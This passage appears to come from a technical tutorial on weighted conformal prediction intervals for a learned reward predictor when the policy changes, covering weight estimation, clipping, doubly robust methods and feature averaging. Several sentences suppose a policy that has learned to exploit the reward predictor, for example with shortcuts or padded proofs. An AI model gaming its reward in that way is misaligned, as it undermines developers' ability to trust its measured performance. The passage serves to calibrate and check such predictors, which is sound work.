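The developer should keep episodes on the same task together when dividing the labels between training and calibration. In Lawal and colleagues' study of jet engine data, when measurements from one engine appeared in both sets, the calibration errors were too small, and coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower, depending on the method, than when each engine was in only one set. Splitting proofs of the same problem between the two sets could have the same effect on a reward predictor.

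### What a handful of new labels can establish

Step 4 is the most direct test, and the only one that can detect whether the expert's standard has changed since the calibration episodes were graded. It also takes a lot of labeling. If ten finite intervals all contain the grade, the developer can be 95% confident only that coverage among finite intervals is above 74%. Twenty out of twenty raises this to 86%, and reaching 90% takes 29 out of 29. At 47 minutes per label, the figure from *OSReward*, 29 labels take about 23 hours. If one interval misses, the developer needs 46 labels. Even if the true coverage is 95%, the chance that all 29 intervals contain the grade is only 23%.

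A small test detects a large shortfall in coverage more reliably than a small one. Suppose the developer grades ten episodes and rejects the intervals if four or more miss. Intervals with 90% coverage fail this test 1.3% of the time, those with 80% coverage fail 12% of the time, and those with 55% coverage fail 73% of the time.

The expert's time may be better spent on calibration than on checking coverage. Nine randomly chosen episodes from the current policy would be enough to give finite 90% intervals without weights. If the expert can label 29 episodes for a check, using those labels to calibrate would usually be more valuable. A check of ten episodes makes more sense when the developer intends to reuse the old calibration episodes for several later policies, because a changed grading standard would affect the intervals for all of them.

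## Estimating and clipping the weights

The examples so far have used exact policy ratios, which require every action's probability under both policies. A developer may not have these, perhaps because nobody saved the behaviour policy or its probabilities, or because several programs computed different values. The developer may also want to compare episodes through learned features, such as a language model's numerical summary of a proof, and no formula gives the probability of such a summary. The weights must then be estimated from data, usually a large set of unlabelled episodes from each policy. This takes no expert time, but the coverage guarantee becomes approximate because it depends on the accuracy of the estimated weights.

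### Estimating weights with a classifier

Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. For episodes, let C be 0 if the behaviour policy produced the episode and 1 if the current policy did. Bayes' rule gives

P(C = 1 | τ)/P(C = 0 | τ) = P(C = 1)/P(C = 0) × w(τ).

The first factor on the right is the number of current-policy episodes in the training set divided by the number of behaviour-policy episodes. It is the same for every episode, so it cancels in the weighted quantile. If the classifier gives probability p̂ that an episode came from the current policy, the episode's estimated weight is therefore the odds, p̂/(1 − p̂).

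If we draw 1,000 unlabelled episodes from each policy in the ten-step example, about 44 of the behaviour policy's episodes and 282 of the current policy's will contain the first action eight times. A classifier based on this count should give such an episode a probability of 282/326, or 0.865, of coming from the current policy. The odds are then 282/44, or 6.4, which is the correct weight.

The estimate is much worse for episodes with ten first actions, which occur about 56 times in the new set and about once in the old. The estimated weight is about right if the old set contains one such episode, half what it should be if it contains two, and infinite if it contains none, which happens with probability 38%. Logistic regression avoids this problem by extrapolating from more common episodes. It assumes that the log-weight is a linear function of the inputs, which is true here because each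 additional first action multiplies the weight by 3.

The same assumption held in Tibshirani and colleagues' airfoil experiment, which had only five input variables. Coverage was 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests, a more flexible kind of classifier. Estimating the weights made coverage vary only slightly more between splits. The forests' intervals varied more in length, though, and some were much longer. About 2% of the forests' probabilities were exactly 1, which would have made the weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped all the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

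Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, also obtained nearly exact coverage with estimated weights, in simulations with up to 100 input variables. But the true weights in those simulations differed by at most a factor of two, which left little room for estimation error.

### Fitting the weights by least squares

Another method fits the weight function directly. Write E_b for an average over the behaviour policy's episodes and E for an average over the current policy's. The aim is a function ŵ with a small squared error, ½E_b[(ŵ − w)²]. The true w is unknown, but expanding the square gives

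½E_b[ŵ²] − E_b[ŵw] + ½E_b[w²].

The last term does not depend on ŵ. In the middle term, weighting by w turns an average over the behaviour policy's episodes into one over the current policy's, so E_b[ŵw] = E[ŵ]. It is therefore enough to minimise

½E_b[ŵ²] − E[ŵ],

and the developer can estimate both terms from unlabelled episodes. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, credit this method to Kanamori and colleagues. If ŵ takes one value for each group of episodes, the best value is the group's share of the new set divided by its share of the old set. Grouping the ten-step episodes by their number of first actions therefore runs into the same trouble at ten as the classifier did.

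### When a classifier separates the two sets perfectly

A classifier that separates the two sets perfectly gives every old episode a probability of 0 of being new and every new episode a probability of 1. The calibration weights are then all zero and the test weights are infinite. Lei and Candès put all the mass at infinity when the test weight is infinite, so every interval is infinite.

This is correct if the behaviour policy could not have produced the new episodes. But the difference may have nothing to do with the grade, for example if the current policy ends every proof with a phrase that the behaviour policy never used. Perfect separation can also occur when the two policies are identical and every weight should be 1, because a linear classifier with 1,000 features can usually separate 1,000 episodes however they are labelled. Testing the classifier on fresh episodes would reveal this,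 because it would be right only about half the time.

Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 does not solve the problem. Each calibration episode then has weight 1/99 and each test episode has weight 99, so a finite 90% interval needs 9 × 99², or about 88,000, labels. A program that leaves out the test episode's weight would hide this failure by returning ordinary unweighted intervals, because the calibration weights are all equal.

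A flexible classifier may also memorise its training episodes. If these include the calibration episodes, it can give them weights that are too small because it has seen them marked as old. Pournaderi's theorem for estimated weights requires that the estimate not depend on the calibration episodes. Tibshirani and colleagues trained their airfoil classifiers on the calibration inputs with no obvious harm, but a developer with plenty of unlabelled episodes has no reason to take the risk.

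### How much coverage wrong weights can cost

Lei and Candès prove that using estimated weights ŵ lowers marginal coverage by at most half their mean absolute error. To see why, suppose ŵ is scaled to average 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes. Then P̂(τ) = ŵ(τ)P_b(τ) is a probability distribution over episodes, and ŵ is the exact likelihood ratio between P̂ and P_b. If the test episode came from P̂, coverage would be at least 1 − α.

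The test episode actually comes from P. The event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is the set of all episodes that are more probable under P̂. Both distributions sum to 1, so the excess of P̂ on this set equals its shortfall everywhere else, and each is half of the total absolute difference:

½Σ|P̂(τ) − P(τ)| = ½E_b|ŵ(τ) − w(τ)|.

Moving from P̂ to P can therefore lower the probability that the interval contains the true reward by no more than this amount, which gives

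coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½E_b|ŵ − w|.

If a developer uses the length-normalised ratio as the estimated weight in the ten-step example, half the mean absolute error is 0.56, so the coverage of the 90% intervals could be as low as 34%.

The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Pournaderi shows that a weight error matters only to the extent that it is related to the prediction error. If ŵ is too high on some episodes and too low on others with the same prediction errors, the mistakes cancel. In one simulation with five input variables, a kernel density method estimated the weights poorly, with a mean absolute error of 0.69. After rescaling, the bound allowed a loss of 19 percentage points, but the real effect on the distribution of prediction errors was about 0.3 points, because most of the weight error depended on inputs that had no influence on the prediction errors.

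A developer can't count on such luck. The calibration data look the same whether P or P̂ is the true source of the test episodes, so the developer can't use them to tell how much the weight errors matter. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward predictor, weights and prediction errors are probably related. The largest estimated weight in the simulation was also much too high, at 36 when the largest true weight was 4.07. Pournaderi's guarantee for a single calibration sample depends on that estimate, and with 2,000 calibration points, the intervals had to be infinite for the guarantee to hold.

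### Using a range for each weight

When several programs disagree about the probabilities, the developer may know only a range for each weight. To decide whether a candidate q is large enough, Pournaderi's cautious rule gives each calibration episode with an error up to q its lowest possible weight, and each one with a larger error its highest. If the test episode also gets its highest possible weight, the interval is at least as wide as the one from the true weights, so marginal coverage holds.

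This is useful only if the ranges are narrow. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token response, an error of 0.001 per token could make the weight 7.4 times too large or too small. Even if the computed weights are all equal, a finite 90% interval needs 492 labels instead of nine, because the rule divides the calibration weights by 7.4 and multiplies the test weight by 7.4.

### Why the weight error is hard to control

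The bound of Lei and Candès is useful only if the mean absolute error is small, and much of that error can come from episodes that rarely appear in the old data. In the ten-step example, episodes with nine or ten first actions make up 1% of the behaviour policy's output but 24% of the average weight. If an estimate gave these episodes zero weight and was otherwise correct, coverage could fall by 24 percentage points.

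Wang and Goel construct a case in which least-squares fitting fails with substantial probability. To apply it to the shortcut, suppose the behaviour policy takes the shortcut once in 1,000 episodes and the current policy once in ten. With 500 unlabelled episodes from each policy, there is a 61% chance that the old set contains no shortcut, while the new set almost certainly contains some. If the old set contains none, a larger weight for shortcut episodes improves the fit to the new set without worsening the fit to the old one. The fit therefore gives shortcut episodes the largest weight that still lets the average be 1, which leaves every other episode with weight zero. The mean absolute error is 1.8, and half of that is 0.9, so the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

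Theoretical work often assumes that errors in the weights vanish as the data grow. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026), for example, assumes that the mean absolute error shrinks to zero.

### Doubly robust calibration

Doubly robust methods add a second model, so that coverage is approximately right if either the weights or the second model is accurate. In Lei and Candès's version, the second model predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the label for each input. The nonconformity score is the distance by which the label falls outside these two quantiles, and is negative if the label lies between them. If the predicted quantiles are correct and 1 − α apart, each episode's score is at or below zero with probability 1 − α. The weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores is then close to zero whatever the weights are,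 so the interval runs approximately from the lower predicted quantile to the upper one.

Other methods model the prediction errors. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses a model m̂(τ; t) of the probability that the error on episode τ is at most t. It estimates the coverage at threshold t as the sum of two parts:

- the average of m̂ over unlabelled episodes from the current policy, and
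- a correction from the labelled episodes, equal to the weighted average of the difference between what happened (1 if the error was at most t, 0 if not) and m̂.

The correction averages zero under any weights if m̂ is correct, and it removes the bias in m̂ if the weights are correct. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves the same property for a closely related equation. A good m̂ can also reduce the noise, because the estimate then relies more on the unlabelled episodes, which are plentiful.

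These are large-sample results, and with few labels both models can fail for the same reason. Suppose again that the reward predictor is wrong only on ten-step episodes that take the first action nine or ten times. In 81% of samples of 20, there are no such episodes. An error model fitted to one of these samples will predict zero error everywhere, and the correction will also be zero. A zero-width interval will then have an estimated coverage of 100% but a true coverage of 76%.

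### Clipping and the raised target

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen level B with B, which limits how much a single episode can affect the interval. It also introduces a bias, because the clipped weights understate how often the current policy produces the heaviest episodes. Wang and Goel measure this bias by the lost mass,

Δ_B = E_b[(w − B)⁺],

where (w − B)⁺ is the amount by which the weight exceeds B, or zero if it does not. Since the true weights average 1, the lost mass also equals 1 − E_b[min(w, B)]. Clipping lowers coverage by at most Δ_B, so the developer can compensate by raising the target from 1 − α to 1 − α + Δ_B. The clipping level only has a meaning relative to this average of 1. Odds from a classifier contain a constant factor, so the developer must rescale them before clipping.

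When the weights are unknown, Wang and Goel apply the least-squares method to functions that never exceed B, instead of fitting freely and clipping afterwards. The number of unlabelled episodes required depends on B and the complexity of the functions, but not on how heavy the tail of the true weights is. They estimate the lost mass as 1 minus the average fitted weight over a separate sample from the old distribution. If the fitted weights are within ε of the clipped true weights on average, a target of 1 − α + Δ̂_B + 3ε restores average coverage of at least 1 − α. The proof relies on the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, which requires the mass at infinity. The paper's threshold formula omits this mass, but a developer with few labels should include it.

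The result also assumes that one of the candidate functions is the true ratio. If none is, coverage can fall further, by an amount the method cannot estimate.

Wang and Goel also prove a guarantee for one calibration sample. With a target of 1 − α + Δ̂_B + 5ε and enough labels, realised coverage is very likely to lie between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2Δ_B + 12ε. The number of labels needed grows like B²/ε² and does not depend on χ², so the result holds even when χ² is infinite. But the constants are large. For B = 20, ε = 0.01 and 90% confidence, the proof requires about 470 million labels. Pournaderi derives a version for known ratios that works with a few thousand.

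If the policy ratios are known, the current policy's episodes give a much better estimate of the lost mass Δ_B than the behaviour policy's. Pournaderi notes that Δ_B also equals the average of (1 − B/w)⁺ over the current policy's episodes, and this quantity is always between 0 and 1. In the ten-step example with B = 20, the lost mass is 0.037. Estimating it with this average over 1,000 current-policy episodes gives a standard error of 0.005. Subtracting the average clipped weight of 1,000 behaviour-policy episodes from 1 gives a standard error of 0.074.

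### A case where clipping works well

Wang and Goel illustrate the benefit with a power law. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1 under the old distribution, and its weight is w(x) = 1/(2√x). The weights average 1, but their mean square is infinite. A weight is at least t when x is at most 1/(4t²), so this is also the probability of such a weight. The lost mass is the integral of that probability from B upwards:

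Δ_B = ∫ 1/(4t²) dt = 1/(4B).

Clipping at B = 10 loses 2.5 percentage points of coverage, so the target rises from 90% to 92.5% to compensate. After rescaling, the clipped weights have a mean square of about 1.8, so 100 labels are worth about 54 equally weighted ones. Since Δ₁ is 0.25 here, unweighted intervals could lose up to 25 percentage points of coverage.

### Clipping with real images and crime data

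Wang and Goel's main experiment uses iWildCam, a set of 203,029 wildlife camera photographs that a model has to classify into 182 species. The shift comes from testing on cameras at locations absent from the training data. Each of 30 trials used 20 old and 20 new locations, with estimated weights and a coverage target of 80%. Unweighted prediction sets fell well short of the target on average. Both clipped and unclipped weighting came close to it, but coverage varied less between trials with clipping.

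Average coverage stayed near 80% for small values of the clipping level B but fell well below 80% at B = 40 and B = 80. Raising B can only reduce the mass lost to clipping, so clipping bias cannot explain this drop. A more likely cause is that a high B leaves very large, incorrect weights unclipped.

An experiment on crime rates in 1,994 US communities gave a different result for one of its four shifts, in which the calibration communities had a low proportion of Black residents and the test communities had a high proportion. Only unclipped weights and weights clipped at a high level avoided severe undercoverage. Wang and Goel suggest that their candidate functions did not describe this shift well. The best clipping level therefore differed between datasets, and a developer with few labels could not have found it by checking coverage.

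Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data, is unreliable for choosing B because a few large weights can change the result. Wang and Goel propose adding a penalty that grows with B to the least-squares objective. In their simulation, one penalty strength worked well across sample sizes from 50 to 500. If the likelihood ratios are known, the developer can instead calculate the effect of each value of B in advance.

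### Clipping in the ten-step example

The table shows how clipping affects 90% intervals in the ten-step example, using the exact policy ratios. The label counts are calculated with the total calibration weight set to its average, and they include the effects of both the clipped weights and the raised target.

| Clipping level B | Lost mass | Raised target | Labels needed with 8 first actions | With 9 | With 10 |
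|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0% | 58 | 173 | 519 |
| 30 | 0.027 | 92.7% | 84 | 251 | 392 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 93.7% | 99 | 296 | 308 |
| 15 | 0.083 | 98.3% | 402 | 940 | 940 |
| 3 | 0.36 | above 100% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

With weights clipped at B = 3, the lost mass is more than three times the allowed miss rate of 0.1, so only infinite intervals are valid. At B = 20, test episodes with ten first actions need 308 labels instead of 519. Episodes with eight or nine first actions need about 70% more labels than without clipping, because their weights are already below 20 but they still have to meet the higher coverage target. Together, they are more than eight times as common under the current policy as episodes with ten.

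Clipping at 20 reduces the variance. The mean squared weight, 1 + χ², falls from 9.3 to 7.0 after rescaling, which raises the population effective sample size by about a third. But clipping also lowers the permitted miss rate from 10% to 6.3%.

No clipping level helps for the 20 graded episodes from earlier. Keeping the lost mass below 0.1 requires B above 13.4, but the heaviest of the 20 has weight 6.4, so clipping leaves all their weights unchanged and only raises the target. At B = 20, the largest test weight that still gets a finite interval falls from 1.70 to 1.03. Episodes with seven or more first actions were already above the 1.70 limit, and 78% of the intervals are still infinite.

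A sample of 308 labels has a 74% chance of containing no episode with ten first actions, and clipping cannot replace that missing evidence. In slightly less than half of the samples without such an episode, a test episode with ten first actions still gets a finite interval, based entirely on the predictor's errors on other kinds of episode. All of these intervals could miss without breaking the 90% guarantee, because episodes with ten first actions are only 5.6% of the current policy's output. Without clipping, the interval would have been infinite, and the developer would have had a warning.

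### When clipping is worth its cost

Clipping works best when the large weights affect only a small part of the new population. In Pournaderi's example of a rare subgroup that grows to 1% of the population, clipping at B = 1 reduces the largest weight from 21 to 1.01 after rescaling and loses only 0.01 of the mass. In the simulation, the intervals had to have realised coverage of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Without clipping, 2,000 calibration points gave intervals 19% wider than ordinary weighted ones, and clipping at 5 reduced this to about 14%. With 20,000 points, it was best not to clip. More labels reduce the variance but not the lost mass, so clipping at any fixed level that loses mass eventually does more harm than good.

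Pournaderi also tested a smoother shift, in which the heaviest 5% of the new population had an average weight close to the maximum. Clipping the weighted quantile brought no gain, however strong the shift was. The ten-step example is closer to this case, because the heaviest tenth of the current policy's episodes have an average weight of 41, compared with a maximum of 57.7.

The developer can choose B before the expert grades anything, because the lost mass depends only on the weights. Pournaderi's guarantee holds as long as the developer does not use the calibration sample to choose B.

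### Leaving out episodes with too little overlap

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching to compute bounded weights without estimating a density ratio. The method looks for weights between 0 and B that bring the weighted averages of a large set of calibration input features close to the test averages. A similarity function called a kernel defines these features. The bound B prevents the extreme weights that classifiers can produce, but if the calibration and test inputs barely overlap, no bounded weights can make them match.

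A selective version therefore also decides which test cases to keep. It gives each test case a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers together with the calibration weights to get the best match. Test cases unlike anything in the calibration sample tend to get numbers near 0. The method discards cases with numbers near 0, repeats the matching on the rest, and gives prediction sets only for the cases it kept. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that, in tests on predicting molecular properties, their approach reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

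Their bound on the coverage error has one term for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. At 90% confidence, the second term is still ten percentage points at an effective sample size of about 3,700, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at an effective sample size of 20. The developer also has to set a minimum share of test cases to keep. If the labels support finite intervals for only 22% of episodes, as in the ten-step example, and the developer sets the minimum at 80%, the method has to keep many episodes with almost no support. The standard algorithm with exact weights needs no such setting, because it returns an infinite interval wherever the support is too weak.

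Joshi and colleagues proposed likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression in 2025 for high-dimensional inputs. The method fits the threshold by quantile regression and uses the likelihood ratio in a penalty term. In Wang and Goel's comparisons, its average coverage on iWildCam was close to the 80% target but varied more between trials than coverage with clipped weights. On the crime data, its coverage was stable for two of the four shifts but fell far below the target when the test communities had a high proportion of Black residents.

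## Averaging out choices that do not affect the label

Clipping reduces the spread of the weights by understating the largest ones, which reduces coverage. Many of a policy's choices may have no effect on the expert's label or the predictor's error, yet each one multiplies the weight by a ratio. The developer can average the weight over these choices, which removes some of the spread without losing guaranteed coverage.

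### Why averaging never increases the variance

Let z stand for some features of an episode, such as its first two actions, and let w̄(z) be the average weight of the behaviour policy's episodes with those features. The current policy produces features z with a probability equal to the sum of P(τ) = w(τ)P_b(τ) over all episodes τ that have them. This sum equals P_b(z) × w̄(z), so

w̄(z) = P(z)/P_b(z).

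The averaged weight w̄ is therefore the probability of the features z under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the distribution of the prediction error depends on the episode only through z, the change of policy is a covariate shift with z as the input. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α with w̄ as the weight.

The law of total variance splits the variance of the original weights into two parts:

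Var(w) = Var(w̄) + E_b[Var(w | z)].

The first part is the variance between groups of episodes with different features, and the second is the average variance within a group. Averaging removes the second part, which cannot be negative, so Var(w̄) is at most Var(w). This variance is χ², so averaging can't lower the population effective sample size. It can't raise the largest weight either, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

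In the ten-step example, suppose the label and the predicted reward depend only on the first two actions. The other eight ratios average 1 in every group, so w̄ is the product of the first two ratios.

| First actions among the first two steps | Averaged weight | Share of the behaviour policy's episodes | Share of the current policy's episodes | Labels needed for a finite 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
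| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 6% | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% | 38% | 7 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 25% | 56% | 21 |

The largest weight falls from 57.7 to 2.25, and the number of labels needed to give the heaviest test episode a finite interval falls from 519 to 21. The variance of the weights drops from 8.3 to 0.56, which raises the population effective sample size of 20 labels from 2.1 to 12.8. The count of 21 assumes that the total calibration weight equals its expected value. About 60% of samples of 21 labels have enough total weight to make every interval finite, compared with about 99% of samples of 30.

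The predictor's output must not depend on the other eight actions either. If the expert ignores them but the predictor gives extra reward for one, the error depends on that action, and z must include it.

### Averaging is different from leaving ratios out

Here averaging has the same effect as leaving out eight of the ten ratios. Leaving out a ratio is always correct if its action comes after the features are settled, because these later ratios average 1 whatever happened before. It can be wrong for earlier actions.

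Suppose an episode has two steps and the label depends only on the second action. The behaviour policy starts with A 50% of the time and the current policy 90% of the time; otherwise they start with B. At the second step, both policies take a shortcut with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The second action's ratio is therefore always 1, but the shortcut's frequency rises from 50% of episodes to 74%. The correct weight for an episode with the shortcut is 0.74/0.5 = 1.48, whereas dropping the first action's ratio would give a weight of 1.

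The same problem arises when a language model writes a long chain of reasoning followed by a proof, and the expert reads only the proof. The correct averaged weight is the proof's probability under the current policy, summed over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, divided by the same sum for the behaviour policy. These sums have too many terms to compute, so in practice the developer needs features simple enough that many episodes share similar values. The developer can then estimate the ratio P(z)/P_b(z) with a classifier trained on the features of unlabelled episodes from both policies.

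### Sketched calibration and leakage

Pournaderi develops this idea as sketched calibration, where a sketch is any rule that reduces the input to features. Other areas of machine learning already used weighting by reduced features. The new results address how the coverage guarantee changes when the discarded information does affect the label.

In that case, a covariate shift in the full input is no longer a covariate shift in the features. Episodes with the same features can differ in ways that matter to the expert, and the two policies may produce these episodes in different proportions. The distribution of the label given the features then changes with the policy, and weights based on the features cannot correct for that change.

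Pournaderi illustrates the problem with two inputs. Labels are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around 0 at the first input and around 3 at the second. The old distribution produces each input half the time, and the new one produces only the first, so the correct weights are 2 and 0. If the sketch gives both inputs the same features, the averaged weight is 1 everywhere and there seems to be no shift. But the calibration labels are an even mixture of the two groups, while every test label comes from the first.

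Leakage measures the size of this change. For given features, it is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any set of labels, averaged over the current policy's episodes. Coverage is at least

1 − α − leakage.

The leakage in the two-input example is 0.43, so 90% intervals are only guaranteed to cover 47% of test cases. The actual coverage depends on the predictor, which uses only the features and so must give both inputs the same prediction. With a large calibration sample, coverage is about 80% if the predictor always predicts 3, exactly 90% if it predicts 1.5, and nearly 100% if it predicts 0.

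The bound can also be close to the actual coverage. In the earlier shortcut example, the share of episodes with large errors rises from 5% to 50%. If the features omit the shortcut and each feature value is equally common under both policies, every averaged weight is 1. The leakage, computed here from the errors instead of the labels, is 0.45. The bound guarantees 45% coverage, and the intervals cover about 47%.

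A cleverer choice of threshold cannot avoid the loss in general. Pournaderi constructs problems in which every rule that sets a threshold from the reduced data has a worst-case coverage error of at least

α × leakage/(α + leakage),

even with unlimited labels. For 90% intervals the result applies to leakage of up to 2.5 percentage points, where the unavoidable error is 2 points.

Among episodes with the same features, leakage arises only when the discarded information is related to both the change of policy and the label. A change in formatting is harmless if formatting affects neither the grade nor the prediction. Discarding something that affects the grade is also harmless if both policies produce it in the same proportions among those episodes.

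Adding features does not always reduce leakage. Suppose the new policy raises two quantities equally, and one raises the label by as much as the other lowers it. If neither is a feature, the two effects cancel and the leakage is zero. Including only one corrects for its effect but not the other's, which causes leakage. Including both removes the leakage. A developer therefore can't find a safe set of features by adding them one at a time until the intervals stop changing.

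### A simulation in which one feature is enough

The main simulation, described earlier as the one where the shift increased the prediction errors, has 40 input variables, 500 calibration points and 2,000 training points. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the noise grows as the sum increases. Part of the shift raises this sum, which makes the errors larger in the test cases. The rest of the shift is in a direction that doesn't affect the label. The sketch keeps a single feature, which is an estimate of the weighted sum, fitted to the training data by least squares. The table gives results over 200 repetitions for the largest shift the paper tabulates.

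| Weights | Mean coverage (target 90%) | Infinite intervals | Repetitions with coverage below 85% | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 inputs | 93.1% | 37.8% | 6% | 4.56 |
| All 40 inputs, clipped at 20 | 89.2% | 0% | 21% | 5.03 |
| One feature | 92.3% | 8.0% | 7% | 4.64 |
| None | 64.1% | 0% | 100% | 2.39 |

Using one feature reduces χ² from 517 to 20. Mean coverage hardly changes, but far less of it comes from infinite intervals. Among the finite intervals, coverage is about 89% with full weights and 92% with one feature. Clipping removes the infinite intervals, but coverage is poor in a fifth of the repetitions.

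In the earlier experiment where the shift hardly affected the errors, using one feature reduced the share of infinite intervals from 38.2% to zero. Coverage was 90.1% and varied no more between repetitions than it did without weights.

A reduced weight is also easier to estimate. When Pournaderi estimated the weights by logistic regression from 2,000 unlabelled points from each of the two distributions, the bound on the coverage lost to estimation error was 15 percentage points with 40 inputs and under 2 with one feature.

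### When averaging produces more infinite intervals

Lowering the variance of the weights can make infinite intervals more common. In an exact calculation with ten calibration points, Pournaderi considers three kinds of input with weights 1, 5 and 1/3, which make up 30%, 10% and 60% of the old distribution. Merging the first two causes no leakage, because the labels do not depend on the input. It gives both a weight of 2 and lowers χ² from 1.87 to 0.67, but raises the probability of an infinite interval from 62.1% to 79.9%.

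With so few labels, test cases with weight 5, which make up half of the new distribution, nearly always get infinite intervals even without the merger. Those with weight 1 make up another 30% and get finite intervals in about 60% of calibration samples. After the merger, both kinds have weight 2, which requires about 18 labels for a finite interval, so nearly all of their intervals are infinite. Averaging spreads the excess weight over more cases, which helps only if the calibration sample is large enough to give finite intervals at the averaged weight.

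### Where learned reductions failed

In the main simulation, the useful feature was easy to find because the label and its noise both depended on the same sum. Pournaderi also tested cases where a good reduction was harder to choose.

When the shift was entirely along the direction that determines the label, using two random combinations of the inputs as features gave only 60.8% coverage. The intervals were also three times as long as with full weighting, because the predictor used only the reduced inputs. Letting the predictor use every input and reducing only the weights corrected the length. But in the model where noise varies with the inputs, coverage with eight random features was still only 74.4% at the largest shift, because the features did not capture the direction in which the errors grow.

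When the predictor uses every input, the sketch has to capture whatever makes the errors larger or smaller. Pournaderi estimated the direction that does this from the sizes of the errors on training data. With 2,000 training points, this estimate was much less accurate than the estimate of the direction that determines the average label, and coverage was 89.0% at a moderate shift.

In a nonlinear simulation, coverage with this single learned direction was 4 to 5 percentage points below 90% at the largest shift, even with 16,000 training points. Using the true direction of the noise gave only 87.3%, because the fitted predictor also made systematic errors along another direction affected by the shift. Adding two features that predict the average label mostly corrected the shortfall when there was enough training data. Coverage with the three learned features was 85.1% with 1,000 training points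 and 92.3% with 16,000. With 16,000 points, 13% of the intervals were infinite, compared with 38% under full weighting.

Results on real data were mixed. On California house prices with a strong artificial shift, three learned reductions covered between 85.4% and 87.2%, while full weighting covered 93.7%, but 28.5% of its intervals were infinite. These experiments used smoothed estimates of the reduced weights, so the shortfall may come partly from estimation error. On a protein dataset, three learned features kept coverage at or above 90.5% under both shifts tested and produced about a third or a quarter as many infinite intervals as full weighting.

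### Choosing features with few labels

The old labels are a poor guide to whether a reduction is safe. Pournaderi estimates the leakage from labelled data from the old distribution, but the variance of this estimate can be as large as the variance that the reduction removes from the weights, divided by the number of labels. The reductions that remove the most variance are therefore the hardest to check. In the ten-step example, the reduction to two actions removes a variance of 7.75, so the standard error with 20 labels could be as high as 0.62.

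New labels work better for choosing a method. When 100 labelled test cases were used to choose among nine candidate methods in the nonlinear simulation, the chosen method's average coverage was within two percentage points of 90% in every setting. But Pournaderi points out that the same labels could calibrate the intervals directly, without weights.

The safest approach is to show the expert and the predictor only the features, such as a proof with its formatting removed. Neither can then respond to anything else, so the leakage is zero as long as the expert's standard does not change. If the predictor has to read the full episode, the developer can test, without any labels, whether altering the discarded parts changes the predicted reward.

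The developer can compute the predicted reward for every episode and use that single number as the feature for the weights. The main simulation above in effect did this with the predicted label. But if the current policy has learned to exploit the reward predictor, the errors at a given predicted reward change, and weights based on the predicted reward cannot correct for this. For example, episodes with a predicted reward of 0.9 may be mostly good under the behaviour policy and mostly padded under the current one.

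### Intervals for a return before the episode runs

Averaging has a second use when the developer wants an interval for a policy's return, meaning its total reward, before running the policy. With only the starting state as the input x and the return as the label y, the shift is in the label given the input, so it is not a covariate shift. The correct weight is

w(x, y) = P(y|x)/P_b(y|x).

This is the policy ratio averaged over the behaviour policy's episodes that start in x and have return y. The construction is the same as before, with the starting state and the return as the features. There is no leakage because the nonconformity score depends only on these two features, and the variance is again no larger than that of the full policy ratio.

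The test episode's weight depends on its unknown return, so the algorithm has to try every candidate value y. For each one, it computes the weight and the resulting threshold, and keeps y if its score is within the threshold. For 90% coverage, a candidate whose weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight always stays in the set, because its threshold is infinite.

Estimating this weight also takes labelled episodes, because the weight depends on the return. This is not a problem when the log contains every reward, as in the studies below. But if an expert must provide each label, estimating the weight uses up the scarce labels that weighting was meant to save.

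### One decision per episode

Taufiq and colleagues developed the method for contextual bandits, in which an agent observes a context, takes one action and receives an outcome. They fit one model of the outcome given the context and action, and a second model of the behaviour policy. To estimate w(x, y), they draw 500 actions from each policy, average the modelled probability of y over each set of actions, and divide one average by the other.

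The toy experiment has a single context variable, four actions, normally distributed outcomes and 5,000 calibration points. A parameter controls how far the target policy is from the behaviour policy. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Method | Coverage: no shift, medium, largest | Mean length: no shift, medium, largest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 90%, 90%, 91% | 9.08, 9.48, 9.97 |
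| True weights | 90%, 90%, 90% | 8.91, 9.25, 9.59 |
| No weights | 90%, 87%, 85% | 9.00, 9.00, 9.00 |
| Intervals taken directly from the outcome model | 90%, 88%, 87% | 8.78, 8.94, 8.33 |

The weighted intervals get about 10% longer as the shift grows, and estimation error accounts for only a small part of their length. The last row uses the same outcome model as the first but loses coverage, so in this experiment the conformal step corrected some of the model's errors. Taufiq and colleagues also tried taking the union of separate intervals for each action, which ignores how often the target policy takes each action. The resulting intervals were longer and had 96% coverage.

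On a dataset of website recommendations with relevance grades from 0 to 4, again with 5,000 calibration points, weighted sets covered between 89% and 91% for five target policies. Unweighted sets covered up to 96%, because a change of policy can also make outcomes easier to predict. Taufiq and colleagues warn that their estimates need sufficient overlap between the policies.

### Many decisions per episode

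Foffano and colleagues extended the method to episodes with many steps. Estimating w(x, y) by simulating episodes did not work, because it requires a model of the environment and few simulated episodes end with exactly the given return. They instead group the logged training episodes by starting state and return, and average the policy ratios in each group. This requires a limited number of possible states and returns, and the averages are noisy when the ratios are very unequal. In the earlier forty-step case, where the maximum ratio was about 170,000, their accuracy bound would require more than a trillion episodes in every group to estimate the weights to within 0.1.

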